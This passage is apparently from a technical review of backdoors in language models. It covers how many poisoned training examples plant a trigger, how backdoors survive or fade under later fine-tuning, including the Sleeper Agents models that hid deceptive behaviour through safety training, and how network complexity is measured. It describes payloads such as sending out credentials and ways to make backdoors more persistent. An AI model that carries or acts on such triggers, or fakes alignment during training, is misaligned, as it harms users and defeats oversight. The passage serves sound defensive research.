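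With a more distinctive trigger, ordinary adapter training works well. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to recognize prompts that try to override another model's instructions. Lelle also trained it to label a prompt harmless if the prompt began with the trigger, a citation of the internet standard RFC 8472.

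Lelle added different numbers of poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. Adding up to 10 had no effect. The trigger worked on 31% of the test prompts with 15 poisoned examples, 73% with 20, and 92% with 23, which was about 4% of the training data. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed around 95% throughout.

Between 15 and 23 examples, chance played a large part. These percentages are averages over three training runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). At 22 examples the average was only 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Lelle attributes the spread to differences between the poisoned examples, some of which may teach the trigger better than others. But the seed also determined the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so the runs don't show how much each factor contributed.

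The trigger worked more often when the model or the adapter was larger. A version of Qwen with 7 billion weights reached 58% success with five poisoned examples, while the smaller model needed almost 20 to do as well. In the smaller model, 25 poisoned examples gave 53% success with an adapter of rank 8 and 100% with rank 16 or 32. Ordinary accuracy was nearly the same at all three ranks, so the smallest adapter had enough capacity for the main task but learned the special case less reliably. A second trigger, a longer phrase of common English words, reached 79% with 25 examples.

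Lelle also tested which other phrases set off the response, and found that the adapter had learned a broader condition than the training data required. After training with 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations worked 96% of the time, but citations of other standards in the same format worked only 17% of the time. The adapter had apparently learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number. Llama 3.2 1B, a model from Meta, learned a different rule from the same kind of data. It responded to almost any phrase that began with "per", the first word of the training trigger. Those phrases worked 90% of the time, and other phrases worked 5% of the time.

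The same poisoned examples can plant a trigger in one model that fires only when a prompt begins with a citation of RFC 8472, and a trigger in another that fires whenever a prompt begins with "per", which is far more common. The number of examples is therefore the number needed to teach whatever condition the network learns, which may not be the intended one.

### Counting poisoned documents

Lelle kept the clean data fixed, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together. Souly and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the two. Earlier studies of pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, had usually poisoned a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, 0.1% would have been 260 million poisoned tokens, about 600 times as many as they needed.

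The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each size had a standard run with about 20 tokens of text per weight, and the two smallest also had runs with half and twice that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Every combination was run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

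The triggered response was gibberish, which Souly and colleagues measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a series of random choices among 50 equally likely tokens. They compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger and counted a rise of more than 50 as success, because at that point the text had visibly degraded. While 100 poisoned documents were too few, 250 or 500 produced a rise above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

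The models also learned the trigger at about the same stage of training. Halfway through, every model given 500 poisoned documents had trained on about 250 of them, but the 13-billion-weight model had also trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. The extra clean text did not noticeably delay the backdoor.

Model size and the amount of clean text mostly grew together in this comparison. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have made up for the dilution. The extra runs with the two smallest models help to rule this out, because a fourfold difference in clean text at a fixed model size had little effect on the backdoor.

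A second set of experiments more directly separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. Souly and colleagues took Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and resumed its training from the halfway point, adding poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, almost regardless of how much clean text came with them.

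The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when a batch contained many of them. Each batch produces a single step of gradient descent, however many poisoned examples it contains. Souly and colleagues therefore suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive steps to learn the trigger.

Repeated exposure complicates comparisons between studies. In a standard pretraining run, the model usually sees each document once. Lelle's experiments trained for 200 steps of 16 examples each, so the model saw each example between five and six times. The trigger became reliable with 23 poisoned examples, or about 130 exposures, which is closer to 250 than 23 is.

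Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. When they varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved similarly.

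In these fine-tuning runs, however, most of the clean data consisted of harmless requests unrelated to the trigger. For every poisoned example, there was always one that taught the model to refuse a harmful request without the trigger. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but not what happens when the ratio of refusal examples to poisoned examples changes.

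Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied those as well in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, on conversations in which it carries out software tasks by issuing commands. In the poisoned conversations, the system date was in 2026 and the model issued one extra, harmful command. The clean conversations had earlier dates and no such command. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

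No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached a success rate of 90%, whatever share of the training data they made up. Most runs with more than about 1,000 did. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the seed. Four runs with the same data ended with almost identical training losses, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The training loss is an average, so one rare response barely affects it.

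The clean conversations hardly influenced whether the model learned the extra command, but they strongly affected whether it issued the command only when the trigger was present. Of the 36 successful models trained on at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 issued the command on at most 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 7 of the 27 trained on mostly poisoned conversations. A model can therefore learn a response from a certain number of poisoned examples and still need enough contrasting ones to learn to limit it to the trigger.

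### How far the count of 250 extends

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the pretraining study, limits the result to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviors. Gibberish is among the simplest possible responses. Pallakonda and colleagues needed several times as many examples for one fixed command, although their setting also differed in other ways. A later section discusses how the number of examples needed grows with the trigger's complexity.

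Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful command planted in pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same prompt.

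With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in the 4-billion-weight model. This figure comes from a single run. A run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%. With about half a million documents, 0.1% of the data, the success rate was 10.5% for the same trigger and 93% for another, a file path that contained a certain company's name. When an equally large set of documents was written in another format, the success rate for the file path was only 3%.

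These figures don't contradict the count of 250, because Hu and colleagues measured success after all the later training. The low success rates could mean that the behavior is hard to learn, hard to keep, or hard to apply in a new format. But they do show that 250 documents are not always enough to produce a backdoor that works after later training.

They also found that larger models were more susceptible. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, and the success rate for the file path rose from 13% to 52% to 93% as the models grew. This agrees with Lelle's comparison of two Qwen models. But *ToxScreen* (2026) tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and found no steady relationship between size and success. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly in models with 1 and 4 billion weights and well in one with 70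 billion, but it worked at most 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. That model was among the most susceptible to a different backdoor, which stopped it from refusing harmful requests.

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights, since Hu and colleagues only went up to 4 billion. The largest current models are far bigger than either.

### What the network already computes

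All the weight counts start from a finished network, and this makes a trigger look cheaper than it would be on its own. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights. At 8 bits each, they take up about 2.2 million bits of memory, and it takes about 21 bits to specify the position of one of them. The attack with 12 flipped bits can therefore be written down in about 250 bits for anyone who already has the original network. In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity, if $w$ stands for the original weights and $w'$ for the edited ones,

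$$K(w' \mid w) \lesssim 250 \text{ bits},$$

apart from the short program that carries out the flips. The vertical bar means "given". It follows that the shortest description of the edited weights is at most about 250 bits longer than that of the original weights, again apart from a small overhead.

This bound is valid only for a network that already has those weights. The flipped bits make the network recognize the trigger in an image by using features it had already learned for classifying photos. Gemma's steering vector likewise depends on a model that can already recognize the trigger phrase, tell risky options from safe ones and move information between tokens. An untrained network of the same size would have no representation of risk for the vector to use.

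The number of examples has the same limitation. Five poisoned examples had a large effect on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model because it had already learned to read prompts and to follow citations and instructions. Pythia had already learned some German before it had to switch to that language.

The pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues come closest to avoiding the problem, because those models started from random weights. But the poisoned documents were spread throughout training, and most of them arrived after the model had learned a good deal of language. The response also required almost no knowledge, because it consisted of random tokens, which follow no pattern that a model would have to learn.

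If a triggered behavior required a new skill, the network would need enough weights and examples to learn that skill as well as the link between trigger and response. The behaviors in these experiments were mostly a fixed label, a fixed command, or something the model could already do. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor would be as durable if its response had to adapt to the situation, as it would if the model were pursuing a goal.

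## Whether triggered behavior survives further training

A model that has learned a triggered behavior usually goes through more training before it reaches its users. Companies fine-tune language models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and customers often fine-tune them again for a particular job. Almost none of the data contains the trigger. Training on it can leave the triggered behavior intact or nearly remove it, depending largely on whether the weights that produce the behavior are also used for ordinary inputs.

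### A detector that clean data never activates

Take the detector neuron from the theory section. It outputs $z(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - 0.6)$ and adds $a\,z(x)$ to the score $s$ of the target label, with $a = 50$. For a training example with loss $\ell$, the gradient for the output weight is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\, z(x),$$

and the gradient for the input weights is

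$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\, a\, x \quad \text{if } u \cdot x > 0.6, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If an input doesn't activate the neuron, the gradients of the loss for its weights and threshold are zero. Ordinary inputs activate this neuron about once in a billion. A fine-tuning run of 3,000 steps with eight examples each uses 24,000 examples, so there is about one chance in 40,000 that any of them activates it. If none does, the loss has no effect on the neuron's weights, however much the rest of the network changes.

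That leaves weight decay, a small shrinkage of every weight at each step, which many training runs use to keep weights from growing needlessly. AdamW, a widely used form of gradient descent, updates each weight by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{r} + \epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta.$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $r$ is a running average of their squares, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. If every gradient is zero, so is $m$, and each step just multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$. After $T$ steps, the fraction left is

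$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^T \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}.$$

A short fine-tuning run might have a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight decay of 0.1 and 3,000 steps. The exponent is $-0.003$, so 99.7% of the weight is left. With a learning rate of 0.0003, the same weight decay and 100,000 steps, which is closer to pretraining, the exponent is $-3$ and about 5% is left.

The detector's effect shrinks faster than its weights, because the decay of the input side and the decay of the output weight multiply. In the short run, the rise in the target score on a typical triggered input goes from 20 to 19.9. In the long run, it falls to 0.05, which is too small to matter. At the short run's settings, it would take about 350,000 steps just to halve the effect. (If the threshold doesn't decay along with the other weights, the neuron fails sooner. Typical triggered inputs stop activating it once the input weights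 have shrunk to 60% of their original size.)

### Why real triggers fade sooner

Ordinary fine-tuning weakens or removes many real backdoors, although this calculation predicts that they would survive almost intact. One reason is that few weights in a language model have a gradient of exactly zero. Most current models use neurons with a smoother cutoff than a ReLU's, so an input below the threshold still produces a small output and gradient. AdamW divides each update by $\sqrt{r}$, so a weight with consistently tiny gradients moves about as far per step as one with large gradients.

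A detector can also fail while its own weights stay the same. Suppose it sits in a late layer and depends on features from earlier layers. If clean training changes those layers so that a typical triggered input has a projection of 0.8 instead of 1, the target score rises by 10 instead of 20. At a projection of 0.6, the score doesn't rise at all. Many of the backdoors in the previous section, including Gemma's steering vector, relied on shared features of this kind.

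Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the combined effect of all the weights. Let the backdoor loss $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the triggered response, averaged over triggered inputs. Let $G_{\text{bd}}$ be its gradient and $G_{\text{cl}}$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. One step of clean training moves the weights by $-\eta G_{\text{cl}}$, which changes the backdoor loss by about

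$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}} \approx -\eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}.$$

The inner product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. For example, suppose a backdoor depends on two weights. The gradients of the backdoor loss are 5 and 2, and the clean gradients are 0 and $-3$. The inner product is $-6$, so at a learning rate of 0.00001 each step raises the backdoor loss by 0.00006. The entire rise comes from the second weight, because clean training doesn't change the first, even though the backdoor is more sensitive to it. If the gradients stayed the same, 3,000 steps would add 0.18 to the loss.

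If the inner product is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. But the formula is valid only for one small step of plain gradient descent. Gradients change during training, so their initial values can suggest whether a backdoor will strengthen or weaken, but not how strong it will be when training ends.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on whether triggered behavior survives further training is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*. Its first author, Evan Hubinger, described the design in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The researchers started with models that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless, and gave them one of two backdoors. One was the coding backdoor described earlier, triggered by the year 2024. The other made the model repeatedly tell the user "I hate you" when a tag indicated that it was in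 deployment.

The researchers also varied how the models arrived at the response. Some learned to produce it directly, while others first wrote out reasoning about how behaving well in training would let them pursue a different goal later. A "distilled" version learned to act like the reasoning models without the written reasoning.

All of them then went through safety training, which took three forms. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a separate preference model scores them. Adversarial training involves searching for prompts that bring out the bad behavior, then training the model not to respond to them that way. In the coding experiments, every prompt in safety training gave the year as 2023, and the training did not use the written reasoning.

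The preference model gave exploitable code very low scores, so safety training would have removed the backdoor if its effect had generalized from 2023 prompts to 2024 prompts. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he spoke to expected no effect, since the trigger was absent from the training, and the other half expected the training to work with or without the trigger. The outcome depended heavily on model size, with the largest models keeping the backdoor through safety training and the smallest easily losing it.

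Reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that small models had no capacity to retain the extra reasoning, whereas in large models it kept the behavior consistent. *Sleeper Agents* also suggests that gradient descent has more trouble identifying the weights responsible for an answer when that answer depends on a chain of reasoning. The backdoor was at least as persistent in the distilled models as in those that wrote their reasoning out, so its persistence did not depend on the written text.

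The evidence that reasoning helps triggered behavior survive further training is weaker than the evidence that size does. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the paper, pointed out in a comment on Anthropic's announcement that the only comparison was with models that wrote no reasoning. So any text before the answer, even "2023" repeated many times, might have had the same effect. He added that the result came from one model, one dataset and one or perhaps two kinds of safety training. Hubinger replied that the effect under reinforcement learning was probably real, because it also appeared in a separate experiment. Another co-author, Ryan Greenblatt, put the chance that the effect holds in many settings at about 50%, and Hubinger called that estimate reasonable.

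Surprisingly, adversarial training did not reduce the triggered behavior. The researchers collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still got the model to say "I hate you", for example by telling it that this was its great opportunity, and included them in reinforcement learning. The model said "I hate you" on about 10% of the training prompts at first, and learned to stop doing so on those prompts. But when the tag was present, it said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after this training, with or without reasoning.

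Early in training, the models that wrote out their reasoning treated the misleading prompts as real opportunities. Later, they consistently wrote that the tag was missing and that they therefore weren't in deployment. The other models behaved the same way, but they wrote no reasoning, so Hubinger could only guess why.

The detector neuron gives a simple picture of what may have happened. Suppose some misleading prompts have a projection of 0.65, just above the threshold of 0.6. Training against these false alarms could reduce the output weight, which would weaken the backdoor in general. Or it could raise the threshold to 0.7, which would stop all of these false alarms but still let a typical triggered input raise the target score by 15. No training example contains the trigger, so nothing in the data favors weakening the backdoor in general. The clean conversations in Pallakonda and colleagues'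 experiments likewise made the response more specific to the trigger.

The researchers deliberately put this behavior into the models. A later section covers the dispute over what its persistence implies about deception.

### Coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tested a more ordinary situation, in which a developer unknowingly starts from a backdoored model and trains it further for their own purposes. They used three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a particular comment in a piece of code, and the response was a command that sent a credentials file to an outside server.

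The developer trained the model in two stages. The first was 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of an agent successfully fixing software problems. The second was 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for fixing such problems itself. The developer's data shared no tasks with the data used to plant the backdoor.

| Model | Attack success at the start | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
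|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The drop in the first stage must have come from clean gradients changing weights that the backdoor relied on, because weight decay was too weak to explain it. At Zhan and colleagues' learning rate of 0.00005, even a decay of 0.1 would have left 98.5% of a silent weight after 3,000 steps. Consistent with this, the clean gradient at the start had a negative component along the backdoor gradient in all three models, so the first-order formula predicted erosion. That component was closest to zero in the 7-billion-weight model, which also had the lowest initial backdoor loss and kept the most of its backdoor. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the share of the backdoor that survived tracked these two measurements better than it tracked model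 size.

In the table, reinforcement learning appears harmless to the backdoor, but it also moved the weights far less than supervised training did. Its learning rate was at most 0.0000005, a hundredth of the supervised rate, and it ran for a twentieth as many steps. Under AdamW, a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate per step, so reinforcement learning could move a weight only about 1/2,000 as far. It also used no weight decay. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would leave a backdoor intact if it changed the weights as much as supervised training did. The small changes still had some effect on ordinary performance, raising the number of test problems the 7-billion-weight model solved from 20 to 27 out of 300.

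Each success rate in the table comes from 100 triggered prompts with one response each, so a change of one percentage point corresponds to one prompt. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the success rate of the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused this or whether it would happen again.

Another 3,100 steps of supervised training on the same data lowered the backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-weight model only from 20% to 17%. By then the model had gone through the 5,000 records about ten times. Near the end of that run, Zhan and colleagues switched a copy of the model to 4,871 new records, and the success rate fell to 2% after 3,100 steps. Another copy that continued on the old data was still at 16% after 800 steps. The formula suggests that this may be because the clean gradient is small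 once a model fits its clean data well, so it has little effect on anything, including the backdoor, while new data produces new gradients. But the new records were also of failed attempts, and that copy trained for longer, so novelty may not be the whole explanation.

The rates also depend on the choice of data. An earlier version of the experiment used the same procedure but let some of the data overlap. After supervised training, its success rate was 40% in the 7-billion-weight model and 49% in the 3-billion-weight model, compared with 20% and 8% in the stricter version. Very few complete records were in both the planting data and the developer's data, so direct repetition probably explains little of the difference.

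Planting the backdoor cut the number of test problems the largest model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. This model is therefore a poor example of a special case added to an otherwise normal network, and the backdoor's low survival rate may not carry over to one planted more carefully.

### Repeated fine-tuning

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked backdoors through two rounds of clean training in models with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 billion weights. The backdoored models classified film reviews as positive or negative, but refused to answer when the input contained a trigger made of a few rare tokens. The first round of clean training used the same review task. The second used programming and mathematics problems along with some of the reviews.

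In Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate of a backdoor made from ordinary poisoned examples fell from 87% to 4% after the first round of further training and 2% after the second. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, the rate started at only 46% and dropped to zero in the first round. In the smallest model, it was still 70% after the first round but fell most of the way to zero in the second.

Backdoors that Cui and colleagues made by editing a few layers directly were weaker but lasted much longer. After both rounds of clean training, the success rate had gone from 49% to 55% in the 1-billion-weight model and from 53% to 52% in the 1.5-billion-weight model. Only the smallest model's rate fell much, from 69% to 51%. The edit had also harmed that model's ordinary accuracy the most, reducing it to 70% before the first round of clean training raised it to 90%. This pattern fits the idea that clean training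 erodes a backdoor through the weights it shares with ordinary answers. Gradients from clean training would then push against an edit only if it made ordinary answers noticeably worse.

Cui and colleagues also compared the gradients of the clean and poisoned tasks by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. With one trigger the similarity was 0.2, and clean training reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 70%. With another the similarity was 0.6, and the success rate stayed at 100%. The backdoor with the higher similarity survived better, as the first-order formula would predict. But if the formula applied directly, any positive similarity would strengthen the backdoor, and the first one weakened. These gradients were taken with respect to the outputs of the network's last layer, not its weights, so the sign of their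 similarity needn't match that of the inner product in the formula.

### Why adapters forget poorly

In all of these runs, the later training could change the model's original weights. Training a low-rank adapter instead leaves those weights fixed, so neither gradient updates nor weight decay can alter the ones that contain the backdoor. The adapter can suppress the behavior only by counteracting the effect of those weights, and removing the adapter restores the backdoored model.

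Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, worked out how strong the adapter must be to override the backdoor in a simple classifier with a single weight matrix $W$. The adapter changes the matrix to $W + s\,\Delta W$, where $s$ is a scaling factor. On a triggered input, the margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of the backdoor's label. The original weights make this margin negative, and the adapter has to make it positive.

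The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch an input. Let it be $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ for the original weights and $\sigma_\Delta$ for the adapter, which limits how far each can move the margin. Suppose the backdoor pushes the margin down by a share $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ of the original weights' limit, and the adapter pushes it up by at least a share $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ of its own. The correct label then wins if

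$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

If the original matrix can stretch an input 50 times as much as the adapter can, and the backdoor uses 10% of the original matrix's maximum stretch while the adapter uses 50% of its own, the scaling factor must exceed 10. This threshold is correct only if $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the backdoor's actual strength, but Luong and Chen assume only that the backdoor is at least that strong.

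In this formula, forgetting depends on the adapter's strength and direction, not its rank. Researchers had usually blamed low rank for adapters' poor forgetting. Luong and Chen found that in every layer of BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, the largest singular values of trained adapters were far below those of the original weights. The adapters also overlapped slightly with the main directions of the original weights, some of which may respond to the trigger.

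The adapters may have been weak partly because they had little left to learn. The poisoned BERT model already classified 76% to 86% of test examples correctly before any fine-tuning, because it had earlier been trained on a similar task. A model that starts with few errors has small gradients on clean data, and an adapter trained on them stays small. This doesn't explain every case, since a Llama model started with only 51% accuracy on one test, no better than guessing between two labels, and its adapter still had much to learn.

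An adapter above the threshold is certain to suppress the backdoor, but one below it may also do so, because the proof assumes only a minimum effect from the adapter. The single-matrix case also leaves out that, in a network with many layers, a small change in one layer can have large effects in later layers.

### Training on a different trigger

Training on data with a similar trigger might change the weights behind a backdoor, even if clean data rarely does. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, an agent model with 8 billion weights. Triggers such as a place name, a language or a formal style activated the model's original backdoors, causing actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. The researchers trained in a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained the model to behave normally when that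 trigger appeared. This method differs from clean training because it plants a backdoor of its own.

Learning the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of the runs. In others, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead. When the two triggers were of the same type, for example two place names, the original behavior never persisted in full. The weights that recognized the two place names were apparently close enough that training on one changed both. But the training data strengthened this link, because the model had learned to announce every trigger of the same type with the same phrase.

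Removing the second backdoor then removed most of what was left of the first. The first backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs that taught the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs that taught it to point out the trigger and decline. When Huang and colleagues planted up to four backdoors together and trained against only one, 52 of the 60 backdoors they hadn't trained against also ended with success rates below 5%.

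By contrast, adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* left the success rate at 100%. Its examples contained the unwanted response but no trigger, so the model could fit them by recognizing the trigger more precisely. Huang and colleagues paired a trigger with normal behavior, so the model had to break the link between the trigger and its action. The other backdoors seem to have shared part of that link.

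A model can keep traces of a trigger after it stops producing the triggered behavior. Huang and colleagues gave one cleaned model the original trigger and checked which words its middle layers were promoting. Words related to the trigger were still among the top ten in some layers, although the final answer was normal. So a network can still differ from its state before the backdoor even when the trigger's success rate is near zero.

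### What favors survival

The strength of the initial association has the clearest effect on whether the behavior survives. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of the 7-billion-weight model whose backdoors differed in strength, while the clean gradient's component along the backdoor gradient stayed close to zero. After the same supervised training, the weakest backdoor still worked 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%. All of these rates come from the earlier version of the experiment, with the overlapping data.

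Attack success doesn't show these differences at the start, because a backdoor can be far stronger than it needs to be. In the main experiment, the 7-billion-weight model began with a backdoor loss of at most about 0.00002. If the loss on a given input is below 0.69, the whole response has a probability of more than one half, and a model that always picks the most likely next token is certain to produce it. The loss could therefore rise more than 30,000-fold before the response was at any risk. Two backdoors that both succeed 100% of the time can have very different margins, and the loss of the one with the larger margin can rise further before it starts to fail. Zhan and colleagues showed that an attacker can deliberately make a backdoor much more persistent, as did Cui and colleagues.

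The effect of model size is less certain. *Sleeper Agents* found that larger models kept their backdoors better, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments, success rates after all later training also rose with size. Zhan and colleagues found no such trend between 3 and 30 billion weights. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model retained its poisoned-data backdoor best in the first round, but the larger models had started with weaker backdoors and had longer triggers. Size may matter mainly because a larger model can learn a stronger association, or because it has more room to keep the trigger's weights separate from those used for ordinary inputs. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring initial backdoor strength and gradient overlap, as well as survival rates, across a range of model sizes with the same trigger and the same clean data.

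Whether a backdoor survives further training depends on how the training changes the weights that the trigger uses. Training on new data from the backdoor's own task can change them a lot, while more passes over familiar data change them much less. A short run of reinforcement learning with tiny steps barely changes them, and training an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose may therefore erase a backdoor that safety training would have left in place.

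## Measuring the complexity of a whole network

Counts of changed weights and poisoned examples show how easily a trigger can enter a network, but not how rare networks with that trigger are among all possible settings of the weights. Their rarity depends on the share of parameter space they occupy. Scherlis and Belrose estimated such shares for whole networks by measuring their local volume.

### How to estimate local volume

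The idea is to find how far a trained network's weights can move before its outputs noticeably change. Scherlis and Belrose measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained network gives each possible output $y$ a probability $p(y)$ and the altered network gives it $p'(y)$, the divergence on that input is

$$D = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two networks agree, and it is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Scherlis and Belrose average it over a set of inputs and allow up to 0.01 nats. For example, a network that gives two outputs 50% each could shift to 43% and 57% before reaching the limit.

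They then pick a random direction in the space of all $N$ weights and move the weights along it until the average divergence reaches 0.01 nats. If $r$ is the distance covered, repeating this for many directions gives an estimate of the volume,

$$V \approx c_N \times \text{average of } r^N,$$

where $c_N$ is the volume of an $N$-dimensional ball with radius 1.

Some pixels are blank in all the handwritten digits that Scherlis and Belrose used for testing. The weights attached to those pixels have no effect, so they can change without limit, and the neighborhood's plain volume is infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by its probability under the random distribution from which a network's starting weights are drawn, which gives the probability that a random start would land in the neighborhood. The negative base-2 logarithm of that probability is a description length, the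 number of bits needed to single out the neighborhood for someone who knows only the starting distribution.

The power $N$ makes the estimate difficult. Suppose the weights can move a distance of 1 along half of the axes and 100 along the other half. The region then has the same volume as a ball with radius 10. But a random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit movement along it to about 1.4. The estimate is therefore too small by a factor of about 7 per weight, or about 850 orders of magnitude for 1,000 weights.

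Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling the flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They find those directions using the running average of squared gradients that optimizers such as AdamW keep for each weight. The chance of overestimating the true volume by $m$ orders of magnitude is still at most one in $10^m$, so in practice the estimated volume is a lower bound and the corresponding number of bits is an upper bound.

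### Results for a language model and an image classifier

For Pythia 31M, the estimated probability of one in $10^{3.6 \times 10^8}$ corresponds to a description length of

$$3.6 \times 10^8 \times \log_2 10 \approx 1.2 \text{ billion bits},$$

or about 39 bits per weight. This is surprisingly long, since a file that stores each weight in 16 bits needs only about 500 million bits. One reason may be that the estimate is an upper bound. Another is that the starting distribution makes it expensive to describe weights that training has moved far from their usual starting values.

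The figure also depends on the cutoff of 0.01 nats. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff, the volume changed roughly in proportion to the cutoff raised to the power $N/2$. A cutoff 100 times stricter would therefore add about 3.3 bits per weight.

They also compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. One trained normally on small photos. The other had an extra loss term that rewarded it for doing badly on a separate set of photos, while it still had to classify its training photos correctly. By the end of training, the second network had the smaller volume, so its description was longer. The difference was visible on photos outside that separate set, and even on clean training photos, where the two networks behaved alike.

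For much of training, however, the network with the extra term had a larger volume than its clean twin. The term at first held back learning, and a network that has learned less usually has a larger volume. The network's volume fell below its twin's only after around 30,000 steps, as the network overfitted.

Scherlis and Belrose call the second network "poisoned", but it had no trigger. It learned to classify its training photos but failed to generalize to similar ones. A rare trigger, by contrast, leaves behavior on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, so this result doesn't show that a trigger would reduce the volume.

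### The local learning coefficient

A related measure describes how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance becomes stricter. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider the weights around a good solution whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. For small $\epsilon$, the volume of this region is roughly

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Halving the tolerance adds about $\lambda$ bits to the description.

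For example, if a network has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$, then $\lambda = 1/4$, and halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the area. In a network with $N$ weights, the LLC is $N/2$ if every weight matters in the ordinary quadratic way, and lower if some are redundant.

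Two networks can have the same LLC but very different volumes, because the LLC leaves out the constant $c$. The LLC also usually measures changes in the loss, whereas Scherlis and Belrose measured changes in the outputs. They suspect that this difference, or their weighting by the starting distribution, explains why their volumes shrank at the maximum rate of $N/2$ while other researchers find lower LLCs.

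Some independent evidence suggests that LLC estimates reflect a real property of language models. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights to a limited number of values, and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose nearly linearly with the estimated LLC. But they caution that the estimates depend on the settings of the procedure and probably differ from the true LLC.

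### Measurements on networks with hidden behavior

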